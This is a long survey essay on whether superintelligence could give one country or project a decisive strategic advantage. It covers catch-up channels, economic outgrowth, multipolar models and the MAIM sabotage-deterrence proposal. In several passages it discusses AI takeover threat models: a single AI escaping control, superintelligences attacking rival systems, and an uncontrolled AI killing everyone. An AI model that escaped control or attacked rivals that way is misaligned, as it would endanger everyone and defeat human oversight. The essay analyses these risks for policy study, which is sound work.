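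*Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a reading-group guide to this part of the book, includes a reply by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considers unlikely. A large state would need a much smaller jump. A country that produces a quarter of world output would match all the others combined if its productivity tripled and theirs stayed the same.

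### A decisive lead in a slower takeoff

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could win even without a fast takeoff. He accepted his opponents' picture of the future, in which AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

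Kokotajlo claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No state ever got 30 years ahead of its rivals, so none could use such an advantage. But if progress is 10 times faster, the equivalent lead is only three years, and if it is 100 times faster, about four months. Leads of that length are common in technology today.

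He argues that leaks and espionage would not speed up to match, because people would still be working in much the same institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. The leader also would not have to out-innovate the rest of the world, because it could use everything others publish as well as its own secret discoveries.

The essay overstates how much progress a six-month lead represents. It equates the lead with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but at 10 to 100 times that era's pace, six months comes to only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times faster for a six-month lead to reach the 30-year threshold.

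In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later identified a more serious mistake in his original argument, which confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 300 secret ideas and its rival discovers 100 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If everyone innovates ten times faster, the same 300 ideas give it a lead of less than four months, and it would need 3,000 to stay three years ahead.

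Whether the leader can accumulate secrets that quickly depends on where its ideas come from. Kokotajlo compares two projects that publish nothing to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. Public ideas are like a strong wind that pushes both cars. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, its lead in time shrinks greatly.

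The argument is therefore strongest for a secretive race, in which each side relies on its own discoveries. The lead in time then stays constant while the lead needed for dominance shrinks. Kokotajlo thinks that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to become dominant. He and Christiano disagree less about states than they appear to. The review quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually "win a war handily".

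But secrecy may be hard to achieve. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies believe China has probably already penetrated those companies. A trained model is a file, so copying it transfers much of the lead at once, whereas human spies may be slow to pass on a rival's ideas. In *AI 2027*, the theft of one model keeps China in the race.

### From better research to a stronger army

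Aschenbrenner makes the military case in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He cites the 1991 Gulf War to show what even a few decades' advantage can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

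From this he forecasts that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, he thinks a few months might be enough, because the first superintelligences could perhaps disable an opponent's forces by hacking before anyone has built new weapons. He also expects that the leader could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can retaliate. He needs this claim for the argument to apply to Russia or China as well as to a country like Iraq.

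In 2024, Aschenbrenner rated China's models as at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories, but he did not assume that the United States would stay ahead. He thought China could build power plants and data centres faster than the United States and steal American algorithms, or steal a finished automated AI researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. In his account, the winner of the race would gain a decisive advantage, and either country could win.

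He also values a lead because it gives time for safety work. A leader two years ahead could spend six months making sure its systems are under control, while one only two months ahead would probably keep racing. He thinks a treaty would not solve this, because a state that broke it could reach superintelligence before the others could respond. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to get well ahead and impose safety rules on everyone else.

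The Gulf War is better evidence for the value of superior weapons than for the value of superior research, because the coalition had already built its stealth aircraft and guided bombs and trained people to use them. A government that had a superintelligence but no new weapons would still need factories, materials and time to build what the superintelligence designed. Hacking might avoid that delay, but any estimate of how much of an enemy's military it could disable is a guess.

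### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also dominate without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, asks whether the leader in AI could become so much richer than everyone else that it would gain a decisive strategic advantage without breaking international norms. Davidson presents his answer as speculative and deliberately leaves out military intervention by other countries.

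Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so if two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between their outputs stays the same. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, and its growth rate may keep rising. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, as Davidson acknowledges. If it does, he represents the result with the formula

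Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. Under this formula an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose that one bloc produces 60 units a year and the rest of the world, trading as a second bloc, produces 40. If k is 0.001, the larger bloc starts out growing at 6 per cent a year and the smaller at 4 per cent.

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
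|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Soon afterwards the formula gives infinite output, which is impossible, so growth must slow at some point. The larger bloc will still dominate as long as the slowdown comes late enough.

Trade determines who can form the larger bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it stopped trading with other countries while they traded with each other, they would outgrow it. Davidson sees two ways it could get past half of world output. One is that AI raises America's share, as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's. Britain's share grew eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and he calculates that a similar increase would take the United States to about 70 per cent. But Britain's growth took four centuries and brought it to only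 8 per cent. The other way is an alliance. On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent, so they would fall below half if any one of them left.

A bloc with more than half of world output could stop trading with the rest, but its own output would fall, partly because no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level, leaving each side's share of the world total unchanged. He thinks a government might accept this if it expected to recover within weeks or months. The bloc could also cut ties gradually, or threaten a break to get better terms.

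Davidson's greatest doubt is whether the leading country could keep its technology from spreading. Even if American companies had the best AI, most of the world's factories and workers would be abroad, and the companies would compete to sell their services there. American AI might direct German workers building robots in Germany, and Germany could tax the factories and study the robots. To stop this, Washington would have to ban profitable sales, perhaps even to friendly democracies. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent this spread. He thinks the effort would most likely take the form of a Western bloc that excludes authoritarian countries, extending today's controls on chip exports.

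Space could make a temporary lead permanent. When the leader reaches the limits of technology, its growth will slow and the others will catch up. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy falls on the Earth, and a country with 90 per cent of world output when the solar system's resources come within reach might claim at least 90 per cent of them. Davidson is unsure whether the leader could take more than its existing share. If it could not, a country with 60 per cent of output would get about 60 per cent of the resources, and the others could still compete.

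Physical industry may grow too slowly for a short lead in AI to matter. Davidson estimates that soon after AGI, the stock of machines, factories and other physical capital could double in about a year. At that rate, a country that started with a quarter of the world's physical capital would need about 19 months to match the rest of the world combined, even if no other country's stock grew. At 30 per cent growth a year, which is in the range Aschenbrenner considers plausible, it would need more than four years. If its stock doubled every month, it would need about seven weeks. A six-month lead in AI would be long enough only in the last case, and Davidson would bet against doubling that fast immediately after AGI. He later added that it is more plausible after an intelligence explosion in software, when the leader's AI would be much better.

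### Whether the leader would use its advantage

A state can have a decisive advantage and not use it. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had one, or been able to get one, when it was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann argued for launching or threatening a first strike on the Soviet Union. The American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency whose penalties no great power could veto. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the other members could outvote him, and the United States then let its monopoly end.

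Bostrom gives several reasons why people hold back from seizing power. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of a tenfold expansion. Leaders have moral limits, and they know that revolutions often disappoint those who start them. Conspirators also have to fear each other. If 60 people out of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can later exclude the remaining 25. Conquest in the 1940s would have meant nuclear war, with almost unthinkable harm.

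Bostrom nevertheless expects that a power with superintelligence would use a large enough advantage over its rivals. Much of his case concerns an AI that acts for itself, which might always want more resources and, if it is a single agent, has no fellow conspirators to fear. Governments would keep many of their old inhibitions, but a first strike would be far more tempting than it was in 1946 if a state could disarm all others at the press of a button without killing anyone, or persuade their populations to give up their weapons. The American example is therefore weak evidence that a future leader would hold back.

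The leader might also use its advantage without ruling the world directly. Bostrom's singleton could be a democracy or a set of global norms with effective enforcement. In 2019 Kokotajlo suggested that a project in control of its AI might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. These possibilities may not reassure the losing side, since the winner would still choose between them.

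### What rivals might do first

The more convincing these arguments are, the more reason a lagging state has to act before the leader's advantage becomes decisive. *The Manhattan Trap* uses this point against advocates of racing, arguing that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing towards it raises the risk of war between great powers. Bostrom also expects powerful states to try to acquire promising foreign projects by theft, threats or conquest, and thinks they might destroy those they cannot acquire, especially if the host country has no effective deterrent.

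How much time rivals have to respond depends on how the leader gets ahead. A takeoff lasting weeks leaves them very little. In the growth example they have more than a decade, but the larger bloc's share rises by only nine percentage points in the first ten years. A government that watched only this figure might not be alarmed until it was too late. Bostrom does not rule out a complete intelligence failure. He notes that President Roosevelt remained sceptical that the Manhattan Project would work even when it had reached its full size.

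Kokotajlo still takes the danger of a race seriously but disagrees with Aschenbrenner's remedy. He and many co-authors wrote *AI 2040*, a roadmap for delaying superintelligence, which he discussed in an interview with Lawfare. The roadmap envisions the United States and China being so open about their AI research that neither feels it has to race.

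## The view that several powers will stay roughly level

The case for a decisive lead assumes that one project can make progress faster than the rest of the world can copy it. The economist Robin Hanson has disputed this assumption since 2008, when he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thought that a single AI might improve itself fast enough to take over the world within weeks. Their exchange became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for such rapid self-improvement.

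### Many small innovations

In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson says that the disagreement depends on how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. If each one makes an AI ten times better at research, the team that finds the first can use its AI to find the second before anyone else does, and soon leaves the others behind. But if each insight adds only 1 per cent, a team with ten secret insights is about 10 per cent ahead, and its rivals may find or buy the same insights before it can do much with them.

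Hanson expects the insights to be small. Research on innovation finds that most of its value comes from many minor improvements, and he thinks intelligence covers too many different tasks for any one discovery to improve them all. He adds that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. He compares AI to industry, which took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might instead have pictured a lone blacksmith creating it and using it to rule the town.

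Yudkowsky's examples include humans and chimpanzees, which have similar brains but unequal power. Hanson replies that humans won because they could accumulate discoveries through culture, and that chimpanzees could not copy this. Latecomers to farming and industry could copy the pioneers and made large gains. If he is right, a lagging power's prospects depend on whether it can still copy the leader.

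Language models have given some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, as Hanson would expect. But GPT-4 also used far more computing power, and the transformer, the design behind both models, was a fairly simple idea. Participants in the discussion of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which compares the two men's predictions, credit Hanson with seeing the importance of human-made content. They also credit Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train new models from scratch instead of reusing parts of old ones.

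Hanson had in mind a small project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources. His argument is weaker when applied to the United States, because it has most of the leading AI companies and many of the small innovations would happen inside its borders.

He has kept to his position since. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) quotes him as saying that the foom story requires an AI to find a far faster way to improve itself, one that works across many tasks and over many orders of magnitude, and also to become an agent whose goals change radically along the way. Yet in a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects AI to move the world economy, which now doubles about every 15 years, into a much faster mode of growth. He thinks the transition would take roughly a decade, and that another, to an even faster mode, might follow within a year or two. Followers would have time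 to copy the leader in a decade, but may not in a year or two.

### Weaker AI comes first

Christiano (2018) reaches a similar conclusion in *Takeoff speeds* without relying on Hanson's claim that intelligence has many separate parts. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build slightly worse AI first. That AI would bring almost as much growth and military power as the better version. The first superintelligence would therefore appear in a world that nearly superintelligent systems had already transformed, and its owner's rivals might have some of those systems.

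He also responds to the chimpanzee example, arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so a small change in what it selected for could produce a large jump. AI developers try to make every model as useful as they can, which leaves fewer large, easy gains for one of them to find.

Christiano expresses this as a forecast, reported in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year. If he is right, governments will see several years of extraordinary growth before the most dangerous period. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

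In 2023 Christiano proposed AI revenue as an earlier sign. He reasoned that, on the fast view, general AI might be earning anything from $10 million to $10 trillion a year when explosive growth begins. It was already earning about $1 billion, which ruled out the lowest third of that range (counting in powers of ten), and he took this as modest evidence for a slow takeoff. One critic replied that a believer in fast takeoff need not predict how much weaker systems will earn. Yudkowsky did better than Christiano in forecasting whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He gave it a higher chance, and AI reached gold-medal standard in time. World output is not yet growing at anything like 19 per cent a year.

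Smooth progress alone does not keep rivals level, since two countries can both improve smoothly while one stays ahead. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) gives further reasons for considering several AI powers more probable than one. He expects extra intelligence to bring diminishing returns and physical limits to slow hardware growth, and he notes that the gaps between competitors are narrow. The first two would make a given lead less valuable, but the gaps have been narrow only so far and could widen.

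### How followers catch up

A follower in AI can benefit from the leader's work in at least six ways. Published research is the most open of these. Google researchers described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design. A leader can keep its results secret, but it then loses recruits who want to publish, and it cannot stop others from making the same discovery independently.

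Staff who change jobs take ideas with them, including knowledge of what failed, which seldom appears in papers. California generally does not enforce non-compete agreements, so a researcher there can leave one laboratory for another almost immediately. Enforceable agreements, security clearances and limits on working abroad would slow these moves. Automating the research might end this transfer of ideas without any new rules.

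Spies can steal either ideas or a finished model. To stop them, a laboratory would have to vet its staff, isolate its networks and give fewer people access to its best models, all of which would slow its research. A company probably could not keep out a determined foreign intelligence service without its government's help.

Some developers publish their models' weights for free. Anyone with enough chips can then run, study and retrain the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Preventing this would require the leader and every developer close behind it to keep their best models private. A company in second place has a reason to publish instead, since a free model attracts users and cuts into the leader's income.

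A follower can also use distillation, which means putting many questions to the leader's model and training its own model to give similar answers. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Distillation saves the follower work but does not reveal how the leader built its system, so it is more useful for catching up than for overtaking. The leader can make distillation harder by checking who its customers are, blocking suspicious bulk use and hiding the model's reasoning, but to rule it out altogether it would have to stop selling access.

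The last channel is paid access to the best model, which a laboratory can use to write code for a competing one. The leader can close this channel by turning customers away or keeping its best model for internal use. Buyers therefore can never count on keeping their access, which is one reason some governments want their own AI systems.

A company that closed all six channels would lose most of its customers, and Hanson points out that an isolated project gives up the income it needs to grow. A government could fund the isolation if it valued dominance enough. Whether rivals stay level therefore depends partly on whether the leader chooses to close the channels. It also depends on how fast the leader improves, because a stolen model may be of little use if the leader has a far better one a few weeks later. None of the six channels supplies chips, which American export controls try to keep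 from China.

### Slow adoption

Even a leader that kept its models to itself would need to put them to use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that putting AI to use will take decades. By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, which changed the world gradually and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from product development, and both from adoption. Each stage has its own speed limit. A hospital, for instance, cannot use a new model for diagnosis until it has tested the model, trained its staff and settled who is liable for mistakes. Electric power took about 40 years to raise productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. If AI spreads in the same way, a country whose models are a year ahead gains little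 from them in that year. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. People can limit a system's power by restricting what it may do, however capable it is.

Slow adoption would limit some uses of AI much more than others. A laboratory that uses AI to improve its own AI does not have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt it, and a government could quickly start using AI for cyberattacks. Aschenbrenner's argument relies on these uses, though new weapons would still take time to build and bring into service. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is therefore stronger against the forecast that one country will outgrow the rest of the world than against the fear of a sudden disarming attack.

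### When several superintelligences survive

The essay "The polarity problem", by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, considers what happens if AI systems attack each other. Its simplest model does not support the view that powers will stay level. In that model, one system wins if its attack time is shorter than its rival's lag plus defence time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think preparing an attack will probably take less time than the lag, and also less time than preparing a defence, at least in cyber conflict with limited resources. Either condition alone is enough for a single winner. In one of their examples, where the lag is probably months while attack and defence take days, the chance of a single winner is at least 92 per cent.

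The length of takeoff makes no difference in this model, because both systems need the same time to take off and only the lag between them matters. Bostrom, by contrast, compares the lag with the length of takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that the shape of takeoff would matter again if capability affected an attack's chance of success.

Scarce resources can change the result. Suppose the leading system needs 100 days to prepare an attack, and a second system, 51 days behind, needs 50 days to prepare a defence. The attack is ready on day 100, one day before the defence. If a shortage of computing power makes both preparations take 50 per cent longer, the attack is ready on day 150 and the defence on day 126, so both systems survive.

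The essay then lets the systems decide whether to attack. An attack is worthwhile if

p × V + (1 − p) × F > N

where p is the chance of success, V the value of victory, F the value of a failed attack and N the value of not attacking. Suppose that V is 100 and N is 60. If failure is worth 0, the leader should attack when its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If failure brings retaliation and is worth −100, it needs a chance above 80 per cent.

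Each additional rival makes a leader's attack less likely to succeed. A leader with a 90 per cent chance against each of four rivals has only about a 66 per cent chance of defeating them all, if the contests are independent. That is too low to justify attacking under the threat of retaliation. If all four rivals share a weakness, one method might defeat them together, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend variety among AI systems. They also recommend keeping each system unsure whether it is ahead, because a system that suspects it is behind expects its attack to fail and has more reason to work on defence.

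This part of the model applies to states better than the first part does. For a state facing a nuclear-armed rival, F could be far below −100, so the state would need to be almost certain of success. But uncertainty about who is ahead may be less stabilizing between governments, since a government that fears it is behind may race harder or sabotage its rival.

### Whether spread power is good

Expecting power to stay spread among several actors is different from wanting it to, and someone who expects a single winner may still try to prevent that outcome. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* observes that most scenarios with AGI in the next two to five years are unipolar, either because a government and the AI companies join forces or because a single AI escapes control. It suggests considering decentralised futures as an alternative.

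The political argument is that no ruler can be trusted with unlimited power. If several states are strong, each can resist the others' demands, people may be able to flee a bad government, and smaller countries can bargain for support. If one state adopts a poor safety method or a cruel ideology, the others can see the results and choose differently, whereas a single world power has no rival to learn from or to stop it. But two tyrannies can check each other for decades without making anyone inside them freer.

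Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply similar reasoning to AI systems. Suppose that each superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with human values. If there is only one, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If there are many, about a tenth will be aligned, and people might survive as members of a coalition. But the calculation assumes that alignment succeeds or fails independently in each system. If all developers use similar methods, it is more likely that nearly all the systems are aligned or nearly none are. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that humanity could die as a bystander in a long war between AI systems, and they call their preference for several systems tentative.

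More powers also mean more chances for one of them to cause a disaster. If each has a 2 per cent chance a year of releasing an engineered pandemic or an uncontrollable AI, ten acting independently create a risk of about 18 per cent a year. Competition may raise each power's own risk, because one that stops to test its systems falls behind others that do not. This is one reason Aschenbrenner wants a long lead.

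Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* makes this objection more broadly, arguing that competition can push the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. He cites the rise of agriculture, which he says came from competitive pressure rather than choice. He thinks a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong advantage for defence could each, in principle, prevent such a future. Of the three, only a world government would end the multipolar world. States that could defend themselves easily could safely fall behind in a race, and states that could enforce agreements could slow down together.

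## The view that the threat of sabotage will hold rivals back

A state that cannot defend itself against a rival's superintelligence may still be able to stop the rival from building one. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made this the basis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence regime they proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a government that bids for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this expectation will deter it from trying.

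The idea of attacking data centres predates MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that in 2023 Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MAIM can begin without such an agreement because it relies on each state's concern for its own survival.

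### Why a bid for dominance threatens rivals either way

Suppose American laboratories hand all their AI research over to AI systems, and Chinese intelligence finds out. Hendrycks and his co-authors call fully automated AI research an "intelligence recursion", to distinguish it from today's research, in which AI assists people. They consider such a recursion the most plausible route to a sudden, large lead.

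The American project looks dangerous to Beijing whether it succeeds or fails. If the Americans keep control of the AI, they alone will have superhuman scientists and engineers, who may design weapons that can disarm a nuclear power. If they lose control, the AI threatens China along with everyone else. Chinese leaders therefore don't need to know which outcome is more likely before deciding to act. Washington could reason in the same way about a Chinese project, and the danger of lost control would alarm even the leading country's allies.

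An American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would face the commitment problem. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney considers addressing this by building the promise into the AI. The United States could require its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. Delaney doubts that the US government would accept such strict limits.

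The argument also holds only if sabotage is feasible. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, points out that frontier AI takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings whose size and heat make them hard to put underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. A leader could fix these weaknesses, but only with time and money that it would rather spend on research.

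*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique by Peter Wildeford and Delaney, questions the first step, that a state could get far enough ahead to dominate, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a small lead into a very large one, and that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. They say a government can't stake its security on the companies being wrong.

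### From espionage to open attack

The possible responses form an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities, which may hit targets unrelated to AI. A state that climbs one step at a time gives its rival a chance to back down and can find out whether a milder measure is enough.

Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already take the lower steps routinely, spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it. Delaney notes that cyberattacks between rivals are also normal, but that upper steps such as missile strikes on another great power's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms. He thinks China is much less likely to take the more extreme measures.

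Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, while under MAIM it acts before its rival's project succeeds, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, although most of it would be prevention. They add that MAIM can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. A government that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start it, whoever causes the failure.

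### A forecast and a policy

MAIM is both a forecast of what states will do and a proposal for what they should do. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the world as already approaching a condition similar to MAD. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed presenting the same idea to general readers, places this slightly later, predicting that MAIM will "become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. Both imply that governments will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone advises them to.

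Delaney breaks the forecast into three steps, with the United States in the lead. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is

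0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

The estimates are Delaney's own judgment. The result is not the chance of lasting stability, because even if a standoff emerged, some country might still secretly try to build superintelligence.

Someone who accepts the forecast may still reject the policy. Delaney compares three outcomes: sabotage leads to nuclear war, sabotage leads to a joint slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States builds superintelligence alone. The choice between them depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help with alignment, and how much better or worse a future shared with China would be than one under American dominance. People who want MAIM to work should favour data centres that foreign states can observe and disrupt. Those who would rather see the United States win should favour hardened data centres and a public commitment to retaliate severely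 against sabotage.

### Measures to keep the threat stable

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends several measures to make a standoff less dangerous. Governments would explain their escalation ladders to each other, so that a rival did not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would hold talks on which projects they consider intolerable, and avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. They would also accept inspections, perhaps carried out partly by AI systems. Controls on advanced chips would keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

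Hendrycks and Khoja expect these measures to develop out of the threat of sabotage. Wary rivals are unlikely to agree to a halt unless they can detect violations and stop them, and governments won't hurry to develop verification without a strong reason. The threat would give governments a way to enforce a halt and a reason to let inspectors in. On this view, MAIM only has to last for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

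Abecassis argues that this plan is circular. A state needs to see when its rival crosses the line before it can make a credible threat, but the plan relies on the threat to get that visibility. He thinks the state could avoid this problem only by threatening something other than the hidden project, such as ordinary AI services or assets outside AI, and that its rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would instead start with espionage and add inspections later. This works only if spies can see enough, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) disputes.

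### Where the line would be

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing the red line at a recursion in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research. MIRI's essay objects that this is about as late as a rival could react. If a recursion leads to superintelligence within weeks, the rival may have no time to detect it, decide what to do and act.

The line may also be hard to find. Suppose that AI makes an American laboratory's research 1.5 times as fast this year, twice as fast next year and three times as fast the year after. People still approve the experiments, but they reject fewer and fewer. China would have no obvious reason to strike in any particular month, and an American government that understood this could deliberately advance in small steps. Abecassis adds that training a model to write software also makes it better at AI research, even if the laboratory doesn't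 intend this. Developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities, and they can extend those abilities after training. A foreign government would have to judge both the models' abilities and the pace of research from a distance.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years between a recursion and superintelligence. If that is too little time, states can use the inspections to support an earlier line. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Similarly, courts enforce laws that demand "reasonable" conduct. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as loose as "AGI" would be useless, but they argue that continuing talks could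 make a vague line clearer, and that if talks failed, the first mild act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

The examples show that a vague threat can restrain a cautious rival, but they are less useful for showing how a state would know when to carry out its threat. If a cyberattack blacks out half a country, the victim knows right away and can still respond a week later, whereas a state that waits for unmistakable evidence of a recursion may no longer be able to respond.

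### What a delay is worth

Sabotage may slow a project without ending it. Developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier version of the model. Abecassis points out that even Stuxnet, a computer worm that succeeded in damaging Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, but both projects continue at a slower pace.

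A delay can still matter if it is longer than the lead. If the United States is three months ahead and sabotage delays it by six, China moves three months ahead, provided that its own project is undamaged. The United States then has the same reason to sabotage China. Repeated attacks might keep the two countries roughly level, but they would have to continue for as long as both kept trying to get ahead.

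Abecassis explains that the threat of delay may be too weak to deter a rival. He distinguishes denial, which means sabotaging the AI project itself, from punishment, which means reprisals such as attacks outside the AI sector. If denial is not almost certain to make the project fail, a determined government may accept the risk. The deterring state would then have to threaten punishment, which would be a stronger threat but much more likely to lead to war.

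Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, raise a related problem. A government that gives up its project loses the project, and so does a government whose rivals destroy it. The threat therefore adds little to the cost of racing. By the same kind of calculation that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply to an attack, a government does better by racing if

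(1 − s) × W + s × M > H

where s is the chance that sabotage succeeds, W the value of winning, M the value of having one's project sabotaged and H the value of holding back. Suppose that W is 100 and H is 40. If M is also 40, racing pays unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If a failed bid also brings wasted money and international hostility, so that M is only 10, racing pays only if s is below about 67 per cent.

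Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent a race. A state can push its rival towards safer methods by tying its threats to the riskiest ones, such as a recursion. The rival must also spend resources on protection, even if no attack comes. If the rival ignores every warning and refuses to negotiate, other states learn that its intentions are hostile and can prepare stronger measures. In terms of the formula, these responses lower both the chance of winning and the value of failing. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe a state would bid for dominance at all costs if it expected such opposition.

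### A prize large enough to gamble for

The formula also shows that a larger prize weakens deterrence. If W is 1,000 instead of 100, and M and H stay at 10 and 40, racing is the better choice until sabotage has about a 97 per cent chance of success. If the prize were infinite, racing would be the better choice unless sabotage were certain to succeed. Nuclear deterrence does not have this problem because neither side expects to gain anything close to unlimited wealth and power from a nuclear war.

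However, a race to superintelligence could also end with an uncontrolled AI killing everyone. If that loss is infinite too, the infinite version of the calculation gives no answer. With finite values, the result depends on how a government weighs dominance against disaster. Someone who expects an uncontrolled AI will set W far lower than someone who expects obedient machines and a cure for every disease.

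Abecassis considers the size of the stakes a serious but not decisive weakness of MAIM. Governments are often risk-averse, and a high chance of losing a vast investment might deter one even when expected value favoured the gamble. But a government that fears holding back would let its rival dominate the world might set H far below 40, and racing would then look attractive even with a poor chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja's main answer to this fear is mutual visibility, since a state that can see its rival holding back has less to lose by doing the same.

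### Escalation between nuclear powers

Rehman and colleagues doubt that either government would carry out the threat. Each country's AI industry has hundreds of possible targets, and they think neither side could hit them all without nuclear weapons. They also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. If both governments still adopted the doctrine, each would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

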